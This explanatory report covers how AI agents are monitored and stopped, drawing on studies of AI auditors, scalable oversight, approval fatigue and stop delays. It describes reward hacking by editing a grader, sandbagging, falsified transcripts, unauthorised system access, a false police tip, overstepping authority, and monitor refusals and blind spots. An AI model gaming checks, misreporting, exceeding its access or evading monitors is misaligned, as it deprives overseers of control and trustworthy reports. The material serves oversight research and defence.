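In October 2026, Hall and Thompson (2026) measured both kinds of error in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*. They reran METR's tests on MALT with five models as auditors, two from METR's original study (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). They also added a second dataset, made up of risky actions agents had taken for users during ordinary use.

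MALT contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them and found 1,014 harmless and 1,676 with some labelled behaviour. METR assumed that the remaining 8,229 were harmless but estimated that this was wrong for about 6% of them, so it reported its monitoring results only on the reviewed transcripts.

The best auditors in Hall and Thompson's study caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging, at thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless transcripts. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, gives 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 71% to 81% for sandbagging. In METR's own tests a year earlier, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% at the same false-alarm rate.

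All the auditors caught a case in which OpenAI's model o3 had to build a system that solves programming problems. The model discovered that its code shared a software library with the program that graded it, and edited the scoring function so that every answer passed. It then wrote in its reasoning that the scorer would now accept every submission. Few monitors would miss that, but Hall and Thompson found subtler cases that the auditors missed.

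The sandbagging result is weaker evidence because nearly all the examples are artificial. METR searched its transcripts for real sandbagging and found none, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag and had another model remove mentions of that instruction from the reasoning. In some of the resulting transcripts, the agent states outright that it wants to look like a weaker model. METR warns that real cases could be subtler and that some would leave no trace in a transcript.

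*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) supports that warning with a harder test. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify them. The second team could question the models, inspect their internals and train them further, but still couldn't reliably identify the underperforming models. The 80% catch rate is therefore better read as the rate for catching sandbagging that an agent describes in its own reasoning.

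MALT also understates how much trouble false alarms would cause in practice, because 62% of the reviewed transcripts contain some labelled behaviour. A monitor that catches 80% of these 1,676 transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,014 would raise about 1,341 true alarms and 51 false ones. If only 100 of 100,000 transcripts contained such behaviour, the same monitor would raise 80 true alarms and 4,995 false ones.

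OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. A monitor with those error rates would produce that ratio if about 4% of transcripts were bad, which is high for a company whose agents mostly follow instructions.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested can't feasibly catch nearly every instance of misbehaviour, because catching more of it brings too many false alarms. They consider the auditors extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. This is easier because it doesn't require working out which flagged transcripts are actually bad. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and it flags 650 of 10,000 transcripts. If none were bad, it would flag about 500. Each bad transcript adds 0.75 flags on average, because its chance of being flagged is 80% instead of 5%, so the extra 150 flags imply about 200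 bad transcripts.

This works less well when misbehaviour is rare. If the actual false alarm rate on this company's work were 6%, the monitor would flag 600 harmless transcripts, and the estimate would fall from 200 bad transcripts to about 68. A company that wants to estimate a rate of one in a thousand has to know the monitor's false alarm rate to within a small fraction of a percentage point.

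Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both models refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording to keep the results comparable. In a live system, a monitor that refuses returns no score, and the surrounding software might treat the missing score as a pass when it should treat it as a broken sensor.

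### Training a monitor to raise fewer false alarms

Developers can train a model specifically for oversight, but the training can go wrong in much the same way as it does for workers. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained auditors to question another model and uncover hidden behaviour. They first rewarded the auditors for more concerning findings, and then for identifying a planted behaviour. Under these rewards, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established.

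Rewarding the better of two investigations of the same model worked more reliably. The auditor also needed practice on models with nothing to find, because false alarms rose without it. In the best version, such cases made up half the training. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored 72.7 for audit quality, ahead of the much larger Opus 4.6 at 68.0. Haiku also scored 99.6 on a measure of avoiding false alarms.

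These auditors conduct conversations, so their scores don't directly apply to monitors that read transcripts. But *Training Deliberative Monitors for Black-Box Scheming Detection* reports a similar result for monitors that judge an agent from its visible behaviour. After training, Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, detected scheming better than several small commercial models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of which had this training. Cheap monitors from another developer make it more affordable to give every transcript a second reader that uses a different model from the worker.

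### AI agents as investigators

After an incident, people also use AI agents to work out what happened, and the output is an account of events instead of a score. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest example. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents behind the Hugging Face attack. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. To read every transcript themselves, the researchers would each have had to finish about 70 a day.

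They gave most of the reading to AI agents, and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI had provided. Hall and Thompson add that the team had to ask OpenAI repeatedly for more capacity, from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

METR called these analysts "often-unreliable AI agents". It warned that they might have made errors nobody had caught, that their biases had probably influenced the researchers' impressions, and that the method would not have withstood deliberate deception by the analysts. Hall and Thompson quote warnings that GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reviewing.

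GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models running the agents under investigation. The analyst may have accepted the agents' reasoning because it reasons the same way, and shared errors of this kind defeat the purpose of a second monitor. Alternatively, any model may tend to adopt the outlook of a long text it has just read. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to give the same transcripts to analyst models from several developers. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether models judge others from their own company too leniently.

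The transcripts were also imperfect evidence, because METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. But the researchers had the messages as a separate source, so they could compare what agents told one another with what their transcripts recorded.

METR merged two categories, attempts to trick the scorer and attempts to tamper with logs, because the program that sorted the messages was especially bad at telling them apart. A monitor's report can reasonably leave out such detail if it states which distinctions the sensor couldn't make.

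Despite these warnings, the investigation reached specific conclusions about how agents had organised themselves and why they had attacked. The AI analysts were unreliable, but without them three people could have read a small sample of the record at best.

### What monitors have caught

The same argument applies to everyday monitoring. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor had read tens of millions of coding sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. It had flagged everything employees had reported on their own, as well as behaviour nobody had reported. Anthropic's fourth severe incident was also discovered only because software read more text than any staff could have read.

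OpenAI's figures show that false alarms need not overwhelm a company. There were a thousand alerts from at least ten million sessions, so the false alarm rate for those alerts was at most 0.01%, compared with the 5% allowed by the thresholds in the MALT tests. The figures are much less informative about how many violations the monitor missed, because a strict threshold reduces real alarms as well as false ones.

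A reader of *How we monitor internal coding agents* raised a related objection, that matching employees' reports is a low bar and doesn't show how the monitor would perform against an agent trying to evade it. Someone on OpenAI's side replied that an agent would first have to plan its evasion, and that the monitor should catch this planning in the near term because the agent's reasoning was readable and the agent seemed unable to control what appeared in it.

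That defence looks weaker for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later in 2026. In safety documentation for the model, quoted by the publication Transformer, OpenAI wrote that it "would likely be unable to catch" covert sandbagging. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that the company's monitors had mostly missed such behaviour. A month earlier, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* had found gaps in the monitoring's coverage.

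On this evidence, monitors are good at finding misbehaviour that shows up in commands, code or candid reasoning. This includes false work reports, which the detector built by Yang and colleagues could check claim by claim against a transcript. An absence of alarms is useful evidence that this sort of misbehaviour did not occur, but it is little evidence that an agent did not deliberately do its work badly. A process model that treats the absence of alarms as proof of good work will therefore sometimes be wrong.

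### Weaker models that oversee stronger ones

A company that wants a trusted monitor may have to use an older and weaker model than the one being monitored. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) models how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the two grows. It treats oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to prevent something, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it.

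Each model has three ratings on the Elo scale, which chess players use to predict results. Its general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two models. The other two measure how well it plays one particular game as Guard and as Houdini. If the Guard's rating in the game is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

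Equal ratings give 50%. A Houdini that is 400 points ahead leaves the Guard with odds of one to ten, or about 9%.

A model's skill at a game changes in three phases as its general ability grows. Below some threshold, the model can't play at all, and extra ability makes no difference. Above it, skill rises roughly linearly with ability until the model plays as well as the game allows, then levels off. Engels and colleagues found this pattern in a simple counting game with a known best strategy, then fitted ratings for four games that resemble oversight.

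| Game | What the Guard does | Effect of greater general ability | Oversight succeeds at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a hidden killer | Both sides improve, the Guard faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | The judge improves; the debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor looks for hidden behaviour in a program | Both sides improve, the Houdini faster | 10.0% |
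| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | The Guard improves; the Houdini stays roughly level | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest of the four rates, but it is barely better than chance because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In the other three games, a random player almost never wins. The Backdoor Code result is a little less worrying than the slopes suggest, because stronger Houdinis won more often by writing more programs that worked. A working backdoor from a strong model was no more likely to deceive the Guard than one from a weaker model.

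The percentages in the table already include the benefit of overseeing in steps, which Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted Guard for the next, and so on up to the target. With n steps, each Guard faces only 1/n of the total gap in general ability, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances for each step.

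Suppose the target is 1,000 points stronger than the first Guard, each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role, and a Guard is 600 points better than a Houdini of equal general ability. In a single step, the Houdini is 400 points ahead and the Guard wins 9% of the time. With two steps of 500 points, the Guard is 100 points ahead in each and wins each with 64% probability, so the chance of winning both is 41%. Five steps raise the overall chance to about 62%. With ten steps it falls to 58%, because the risk of failure in the extra steps outweighs the benefit of making each step smaller.

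If Guards and Houdinis of equal general ability are evenly matched, oversight in a single step succeeds only 0.3% of the time, and adding steps lowers that rate further. However small each step is, the next model is still slightly stronger than its Guard, so the Guard has less than an even chance of winning, and the chance that every Guard in the chain wins falls with each added game.

Steps therefore help when a Guard has a clear advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, Guards gain more from general ability than Houdinis do, so the best number of steps grows with the gap. In Backdoor Code the Guard starts ahead but the Houdini catches up. Two steps are best there for a middle range of gaps, and one step is best for smaller or larger gaps. In all four games the chance of success generally falls as the gap widens, even with the best number of steps.

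These estimates assume that the fitted lines continue without levelling off and that the outcome of one step doesn't affect the next. Engels and colleagues accept that real steps may depend on one another. The models were also playing a role assigned by a prompt, and the backdoors only had to pass automated tests, so many would have been obvious to a person.

The method may prove more useful than the percentages. A company could have monitors of different strengths check several agents on its own kind of work and plot how the monitors and agents improve. If the agents improve faster, as in Backdoor Code, a monitor that is adequate for this year's agents may fail with next year's, and adding another layer of models above it might make the result worse.

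## Delay and the power to stop

A monitor model can read a transcript correctly and still be no help, because the harm may be done before anyone acts on the alarm. A stop prevents a loss only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to carry out the stop < time from the first detectable sign to the loss.

Time to detect starts at the first detectable sign, the earliest moment when a monitor with the right information could have noticed a problem. It therefore includes any time the transcript goes unread.

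Suppose an agent works for two hours and takes one consequential action, such as changing a file or sending a message, every 20 seconds. The monitor reads the transcript only after the session ends and needs 30 minutes to score it. The reviewer then needs another 30 minutes to decide. If the first sign of trouble came at the start of the session, three hours pass before anyone orders a stop. In that time the agent takes 540 actions, 360 during the session and 180 on whatever task it starts next.

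Most of that delay comes from waiting for the session to end. A monitor that scored the transcript in one minute instead of 30 would cut the delay by 87 actions, while one that read it as the agent worked could cut it by 360 or more. The 30-minute figure is realistic, since Carlucci and colleagues put the gap between the end of a session and human review at about that length, based on OpenAI's published description. Some agents work on one task for a whole day, so a warning sign in the first minute would go unreviewed for more than 24 hours.

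The time available to stop an agent before a loss varies widely. An agent that copies a database one row at a time may need hours to do serious damage, so a review after 20 minutes could be soon enough. An agent that emails a customer's file does the damage with one command, and the first sign may be a line of reasoning only a few seconds earlier, which is too late for a person to review it. A company therefore needs a separate time limit for each loss, and for some losses only a check before the action can meet that limit.

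### Late stop commands

In Carlucci and colleagues' control structure, the safety and security team can shut down a running agent. One of the unsafe control actions they list is giving the shutdown command after the agent has produced harmful output. They pick out two scenarios that lead to this. In one, the team knows it must act, but the company's decision procedure takes so long that shutting down the agent no longer helps. In the other, the warning exists at the source but is delayed, queued or lost on its way to the team.

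These scenarios need different repairs. Suppose the reviewer at the appointment company knows at 2:05 that a worker is sending out records, but company rules require the safety team to agree before the reviewer can stop it, and the team meets at 3:00. A faster monitor would not get the worker stopped any sooner. The reviewer needs advance permission to stop the worker without the team's agreement.

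The same problem affects code changes. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a monitor that reads sessions afterwards may not report until a change has been reviewed or merged into the company's code. The decision to merge then rests on the developer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, and fixed rules, but not on the monitor's findings. Once the change is merged, automated systems may already be using it, so stopping the agent doesn't stop the harm. The company documents used in the analysis also describe a classifier that can block single actions in the most autonomous uses, but the developers had not evaluated it against their own list of risks.

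Carrying out the stop takes time as well. Another controller may have to relay the command, or the agent may have moved to a different machine. Some shutdown procedures wait for the agent to cooperate, so an unresponsive agent can delay them indefinitely. A warning before shutdown lets an agent finish what it is doing, but it also gives a misbehaving agent time to act before it is stopped.

### How delay builds up across layers

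Each layer that an alarm passes through adds a delay. The table shows these delays, using invented times, for a larger company where the agent still acts every 20 seconds and only a senior manager may order a stop.

| Step | Time taken | Total so far | Actions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor model scores the latest part of the transcript | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 6 |
| Human reviewer opens the alarm and reads the evidence | 15 minutes | 17 minutes | 51 |
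| Safety team discusses it | 30 minutes | 47 minutes | 141 |
| Senior manager approves a stop | 45 minutes | 92 minutes | 276 |
| The command goes back down to the agent | 5 minutes | 97 minutes | 291 |

Each layer's response time is defensible on its own. If the reviewer could stop the agent directly with a command that took a minute, the total delay would be 18 minutes, in which the agent would take 54 actions. People in the upper layers could still discuss the case afterwards and decide whether to restart the agent.

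Reporting or checking on a schedule adds a delay that is easy to overlook. If a manager checks messages once an hour, each message waits 30 minutes on average. The safety team at the appointment company gets a weekly count of alarms, so an alarm waits three and a half days on average before the team sees it in the count. That is soon enough to adjust a threshold but too late to stop an agent.

### Sixty changes an hour

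So far, someone has been free to review each alarm or change. Suppose agents submit 60 changes an hour and the reviewer clears 10. The backlog grows by 50 an hour. After one hour, a new change faces a five-hour wait, and after an eight-hour day the backlog is 400 changes, or 40 hours of work. If alarms go into the same queue, they wait just as long.

Six reviewers would match the average inflow, but a queue can be long even when capacity slightly exceeds demand. Changes arrive in bursts, and some take much longer to review than others. For one reviewer who clears 10 an hour on average, with random arrivals and random review times, the standard formula from queueing theory gives an average time from submission to decision of

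1 / (10 − a) hours,

where a is the number of changes arriving per hour. Five an hour take 12 minutes each on average, nine an hour take an hour, and 9.9 an hour take ten hours. A reviewer who looks fully used on a manager's spreadsheet may therefore be far too slow for a safety constraint.

Software companies already have a milder version of this problem. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from Faros AI, a software vendor, on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, but review time rose by 91% and the average change was 154% larger. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on code written by people. It also cites a finding that many AI-written changes get no review, which can keep the queue from growing.

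AI tools can help with review, but a company can't count on them to clear the backlog, because reviewers already use them widely. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people, 82% of whom had used AI for review.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site for tips about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude filled in the site's form to say it might have information about one of the cases. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

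Two losses were possible here, and the timing condition applies differently to each. The first, a false tip in police records, occurred as soon as Claude submitted the form, so only a check before submission could have prevented it. The second, detectives spending time on the tip or questioning somebody because of it, could have been days away, and an alarm on 18 July would have left time to warn the police. The site's spam screening prevented the second loss, but Anthropic did not control that screening and could not rely on it.

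The missing feedback path was the one from the agent's browser to the people at Anthropic responsible for the job. They could have known at the time that an agent had written the tip, and they had the power to end the run. The police had the tip but apparently no sign of where it came from. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests why the path was missing. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the runs had ended.

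The later search for such cases also took time. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that most of the cases Anthropic disclosed in October came from a review that began in July. The review started with cybersecurity tests, then widened to other runs with possible internet access, and looked for severe incidents before minor ones. That order was sensible, but it meant that a false tip would be found late. The dates alone don't show how much of the 81 days passed before Anthropic found the tip and how much passed between finding it and telling the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of these cases as minimal.

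Outsiders can sometimes supply the missing feedback. Rijo notes that in another of the October cases, the operator of a link-shortening service contacted Anthropic. But this depends on somebody noticing the problem and knowing whom to contact.

A more serious incident went undetected for longer. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company's first search missed the relevant transcripts, and that it came across them in August while assembling material for METR. According to the report, the company ran a much larger scan only after this discovery and found nothing else as severe.

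### Checking before the action

With a check before each action, preventing a loss no longer depends on responding to an alarm in time. Anthropic built such a check for its test environments after the summer's incidents. When a classifier detects an attempt to probe or escape the environment, or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. According to Rijo, Anthropic said in October that its new tooling had blocked every case in its report. The company already knew about those cases, so this is weaker evidence about new kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic also switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that the tooling was reliable. While access is off, it can't run tests that need the live web.

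The routine delay depends on how many actions the company checks. If an automatic check of each action takes two seconds, it adds 12 minutes to the two-hour session with 360 actions. If a person takes one minute to approve each action, it adds six hours.

False stops can disrupt work more than the waiting does. Suppose the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, its errors are independent, and each block ends the task. A harmless session of 360 actions then has a 0.99³⁶⁰, or about 3%, chance of finishing. With a false alarm rate of 0.01%, the chance rises to 96%. A monitor that works well for reviewing finished transcripts may therefore be useless for checking every command before it runs. The company can reduce the disruption by checking only the few actions that could cause an immediate loss.

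It could also block the single action and let the agent continue, but then the agent may look for another route. Carlucci and colleagues list this as a loss scenario, and most of the behaviour in Anthropic's October report was of this kind. Ending the task closes off the other routes, but then every false alarm loses the whole task.

### Undoing, holding and slowing down

Other remedies lengthen the time before the loss. If deleted files go to a bin for a week, a deletion does no lasting damage until the week is over. Sending an email can't be undone, but the company can hold it for an hour first. For agents that act faster than people can intervene, Carlucci and colleagues similarly propose slowing the agents down or buffering their output until oversight catches up.

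Reversibility causes few false stops, because the agent keeps working, but it creates more work later, when somebody has to undo something. If the reviewer finds a bad change after three hours, the agents have submitted another 180 changes by then. If one in ten builds on the bad change, somebody has to check or redo 18 of them. The correction can also introduce new faults, which is another of the scenarios in Carlucci and colleagues' list. Holding output slows the work sooner, since an agent that needs a reply to its email waits an extra hour for it.

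A rate limit reduces what an agent can do before the stop arrives. It doesn't stop any agent by mistake, but it slows harmless work along with harmful work. To keep the agent in the first example to 10 actions during the three-hour delay, the company would have to allow only one every 18 minutes. At that rate, the two-hour session would take 108 hours. A limit makes more sense for a narrow class of actions, such as posts to outside sites, though the first post it allows may be the harmful one.

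Rate limits suit review queues better. If the company accepts only eight changes an hour, a reviewer who clears ten will decide on each within half an hour on average. The company turns away the agents' other 52 changes each hour, but most of those would have sat unread. Anthropic did something comparable with its training environments, the practice tasks a model learns from. By spring 2026 it was producing them faster than it could vet them, and a person had to judge every one its monitors flagged. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt the review process, and marked more than 10% of the environments in use for repair.

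### Pausing when nobody answers

An alarm may still go off at two in the morning and nobody opens it. In many systems the agent then carries on, so silence has the same effect as approval. With an automatic pause, the alarm starts a timer, and the software suspends the agent unless a person decides before time runs out.

The timing condition limits how long the timer can run. If a loss could occur 15 minutes after the first sign, and detection takes two minutes and pausing takes one, the timer must be shorter than 12 minutes. An automatic receipt from the reviewer's inbox should not count as an answer, because nobody has looked at the evidence. The same default can cover a monitor that crashes or refuses to score a transcript.

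An automatic pause also removes the need to find someone with the authority to stop the agent at night, which matters because the published frameworks don't specify who makes some of the decisions to restrict a model. Someone must still be responsible for the pause rule and decide when the agent may restart.

The main drawback is idle time. Suppose eight workers each run four two-hour sessions overnight, the monitor wrongly flags 5% of sessions, and a paused worker stays paused until morning. The company loses about a tenth of the night's work. It could reduce this loss by paying somebody to be on call, or by moving the paused worker to a task with no access to sensitive data.

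A pause can also do damage. If a worker is moving customer records and has deleted the old copy but not yet written the new one, stopping it there leaves the records missing. A stopped worker may also keep exclusive access to a file that the others need. Carlucci and colleagues include both cases, and add that a false stop can erode trust, making people less willing to order or obey the next one. Pausing only between complete operations avoids half-finished changes but lengthens the time to stop. If the worker is repairing an outage of the appointment service, the pause prolongs one of the losses the company wants to avoid.

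The appointment company could reasonably use a different remedy for each type of action. Workers could query invented data freely, because mistakes there do little harm. Code changes could wait until the monitor has read the transcript, and the company could keep a way to reverse them. Posts to outside sites are rare and permanent, so a person could approve each one, with the worker paused if nobody answers.

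That last rule would have held back the fault report that included three real customers, at least until somebody read it. Because the company's policy was out of date, an automatic check would have caught the report only by querying the test database before the post went out.

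## Human reviewers and the limits of attention

Holding a message until a person approves it prevents a leak only if that person recognises the danger. At the appointment company, the reviewer would have had to realise that three rows of supposedly invented data described real customers. To catch such problems, a reviewer needs an accurate picture of what the agents are doing, time to form that picture, and the skill to judge it. A reviewer can start with all three and gradually lose them, and the control structure diagram will not show the change.

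### More output than anyone can read

Anthropic has measured the shortage of time among its own staff. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 employees' interactive agents worked six hours for every hour the employees did. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. In the research teams the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*.

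Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, notes that agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person to answer. Employees who want faster results can get them by answering sooner, and the quickest answer is usually yes. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, observes that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. For most safety constraints, the danger is a hurried approval rather than an idle agent.

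The requests are also hard to rank. Fortin quotes an engineer who compared the job to babysitting a child who sounds equally alarmed about an unopened juice box and a cut finger. The controller gets the feedback promptly but can't tell from it where to look first.

Employees responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work, such as building tools to see what their agents are doing and monitoring pipelines. The Korean summary puts the growth in meta-work's share at 10% to 22%. Anthropic is an unusual company, though. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. Testing code and orchestrating other agents or pipelines together made up only 5% of those sessions. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but most users were not yet spending their days managing fleets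 of agents.

### Approving without reading

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines approval fatigue as when people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Claude Code originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file, which could mean dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users were approving 97% of these requests by August 2026. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* discusses an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

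A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of commands. To measure attention, someone has to plant a command that the reviewer should reject.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic classifier, which checks each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

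The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer, but they knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The drop over a session looks like fatigue, although people who clicked through 50 requests may have differed from the start from those who hadn't got that far. Anthropic also sells the classifier that won the comparison. It gives no matching figure for harmless commands that the classifier blocked, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

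Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong, probably explains some of the other misses. It can affect the first request of the day as easily as the fiftieth.

In these results, a habitual approver also added little to an automatic check. The classifier let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers rejected only six of those. Using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of the classifier's 937, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's.

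Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so differences between users may explain part of the gap.

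### The failures people miss

Reviewers form their picture of an agent partly from the failures they have seen. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) studied those failures using 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. It lists 23 ways an agent can let down the person who delegated a task to it. A language model then searched all the posts for examples and found 6,623 in 4,367 posts.

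| Group of failures | Share of examples | One user's complaint, in outline |
|---|---|---|
| Running on, wasting resources or stopping early | 29.0% | The agent apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times |
| Ignoring instructions or the agreed plan | 26.8% | The user approved a plan and the agent did something else |
| Misreporting | 17.3% | The agent reported updating 15 files, but had missed one |
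| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | An agent meant only to advise began rewriting the text |
| Overconfidence, flattery and similar | 6.8% | The agent agreed eagerly with all feedback |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | The agent revealed customers' names and reservation times |
| Gaming a measure | 1.9% | The agent closed support tickets before customers confirmed a fix |

Compared with human annotations, the search averaged 95% precision across the categories but missed about a third of what the annotators found. The shares describe what people post about, and Mittal and colleagues warn that Reddit users probably over-report dramatic failures. The researchers used the posts to find types of failure, then surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026 to learn how common each type was.

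Each participant read short scenarios for five of the 23 failure types. For each one, they marked whether they had experienced it and rated how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. Participants considered the most serious failures the hardest to notice. They also rated failures they had experienced as easier to notice than those they merely thought plausible.

Participants most often reported failures that appear directly in the conversation. Fifteen of 17 people had seen an agent give in to them despite the evidence, while only one of 14 had seen an agent expose information. Leaks may be that rare, or people may not notice them. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, although the failure types that participants rated as easier to notice tended to be the ones more of them had experienced. At the appointment company, the reviewer who approved the invoice workaround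 would have said, and believed, that no agent there had ever exposed a customer's details.

Memory was also a poor sensor. Before showing participants any scenarios, the researchers asked them to recall a failure they had experienced. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific one, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 types. After participants read the scenarios, every type was recognised from experience by at least one of them. Thirteen of 16 had encountered excessive flattery or apology, but nobody had mentioned it before reading the scenarios. This is a problem for the appointment company's safety team, which learns about agents only from a weekly alarm count and whatever incidents the reviewer remembers to report.

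The sample was small, with 14 to 17 ratings per failure, and 45% of participants worked in software engineering. The noticeability scores are also opinions about written scenarios. Anthropic's planted command better tests whether people notice danger, but it covers only one kind of danger.

### Does oversight damage the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents gradually destroys the abilities that oversight depends on, and that current agent design speeds this up.

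Mitchell and colleagues start with the user's double role. A developer who delegates a task wants it finished, but also has to judge whether each step is safe. The agent produces reasoning, plans and tool calls faster than anyone can follow and repeatedly stops for permission, so the user starts to rely on shortcuts. The user also gets less practice at the work and becomes less able to spot a bad step. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to the "irony of automation" described by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983. Automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators skilled, but leaves them to handle the rare emergencies that need the most skill.

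Developers often use human approvals to train or evaluate their systems. Tired reviewers, like graders who see only an agent's summary, may then reward whatever reads smoothly, which makes the next reviewer's job even harder.

This position paper reviews other people's research, and some steps in its argument have better support than others. The shortcuts are well documented. Mitchell and colleagues cite work by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Anthropic's experiment now supports the claim that attention declines within a session, with the reservations above.

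The evidence for skill loss is less direct. One study they cite, which they describe as initial evidence, found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing essays is very different from reviewing an agent's commands. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* summarizes an earlier internal study in which engineers reported taking on work in new areas while losing deep expertise through lack of practice. They worried that they needed these same skills to supervise Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that its engineers are in a privileged position, with early access to new tools, and they were using Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at the time. Self-reports can't show whether those engineers catch fewer errors than they used to. Testing that would require planting errors for the same reviewers over months or years.

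The training loop is so far only an argument. Developers train on human feedback, and Guo and colleagues found that agents sometimes conceal failures. But Mitchell and colleagues present no case in which reviewers' fatigue changed their approvals, those approvals changed the model, and the changed model received worse oversight as a result.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. That difference is real, but there is some evidence of adaptation. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen above 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted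 the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users watching for trouble instead of checking every step.

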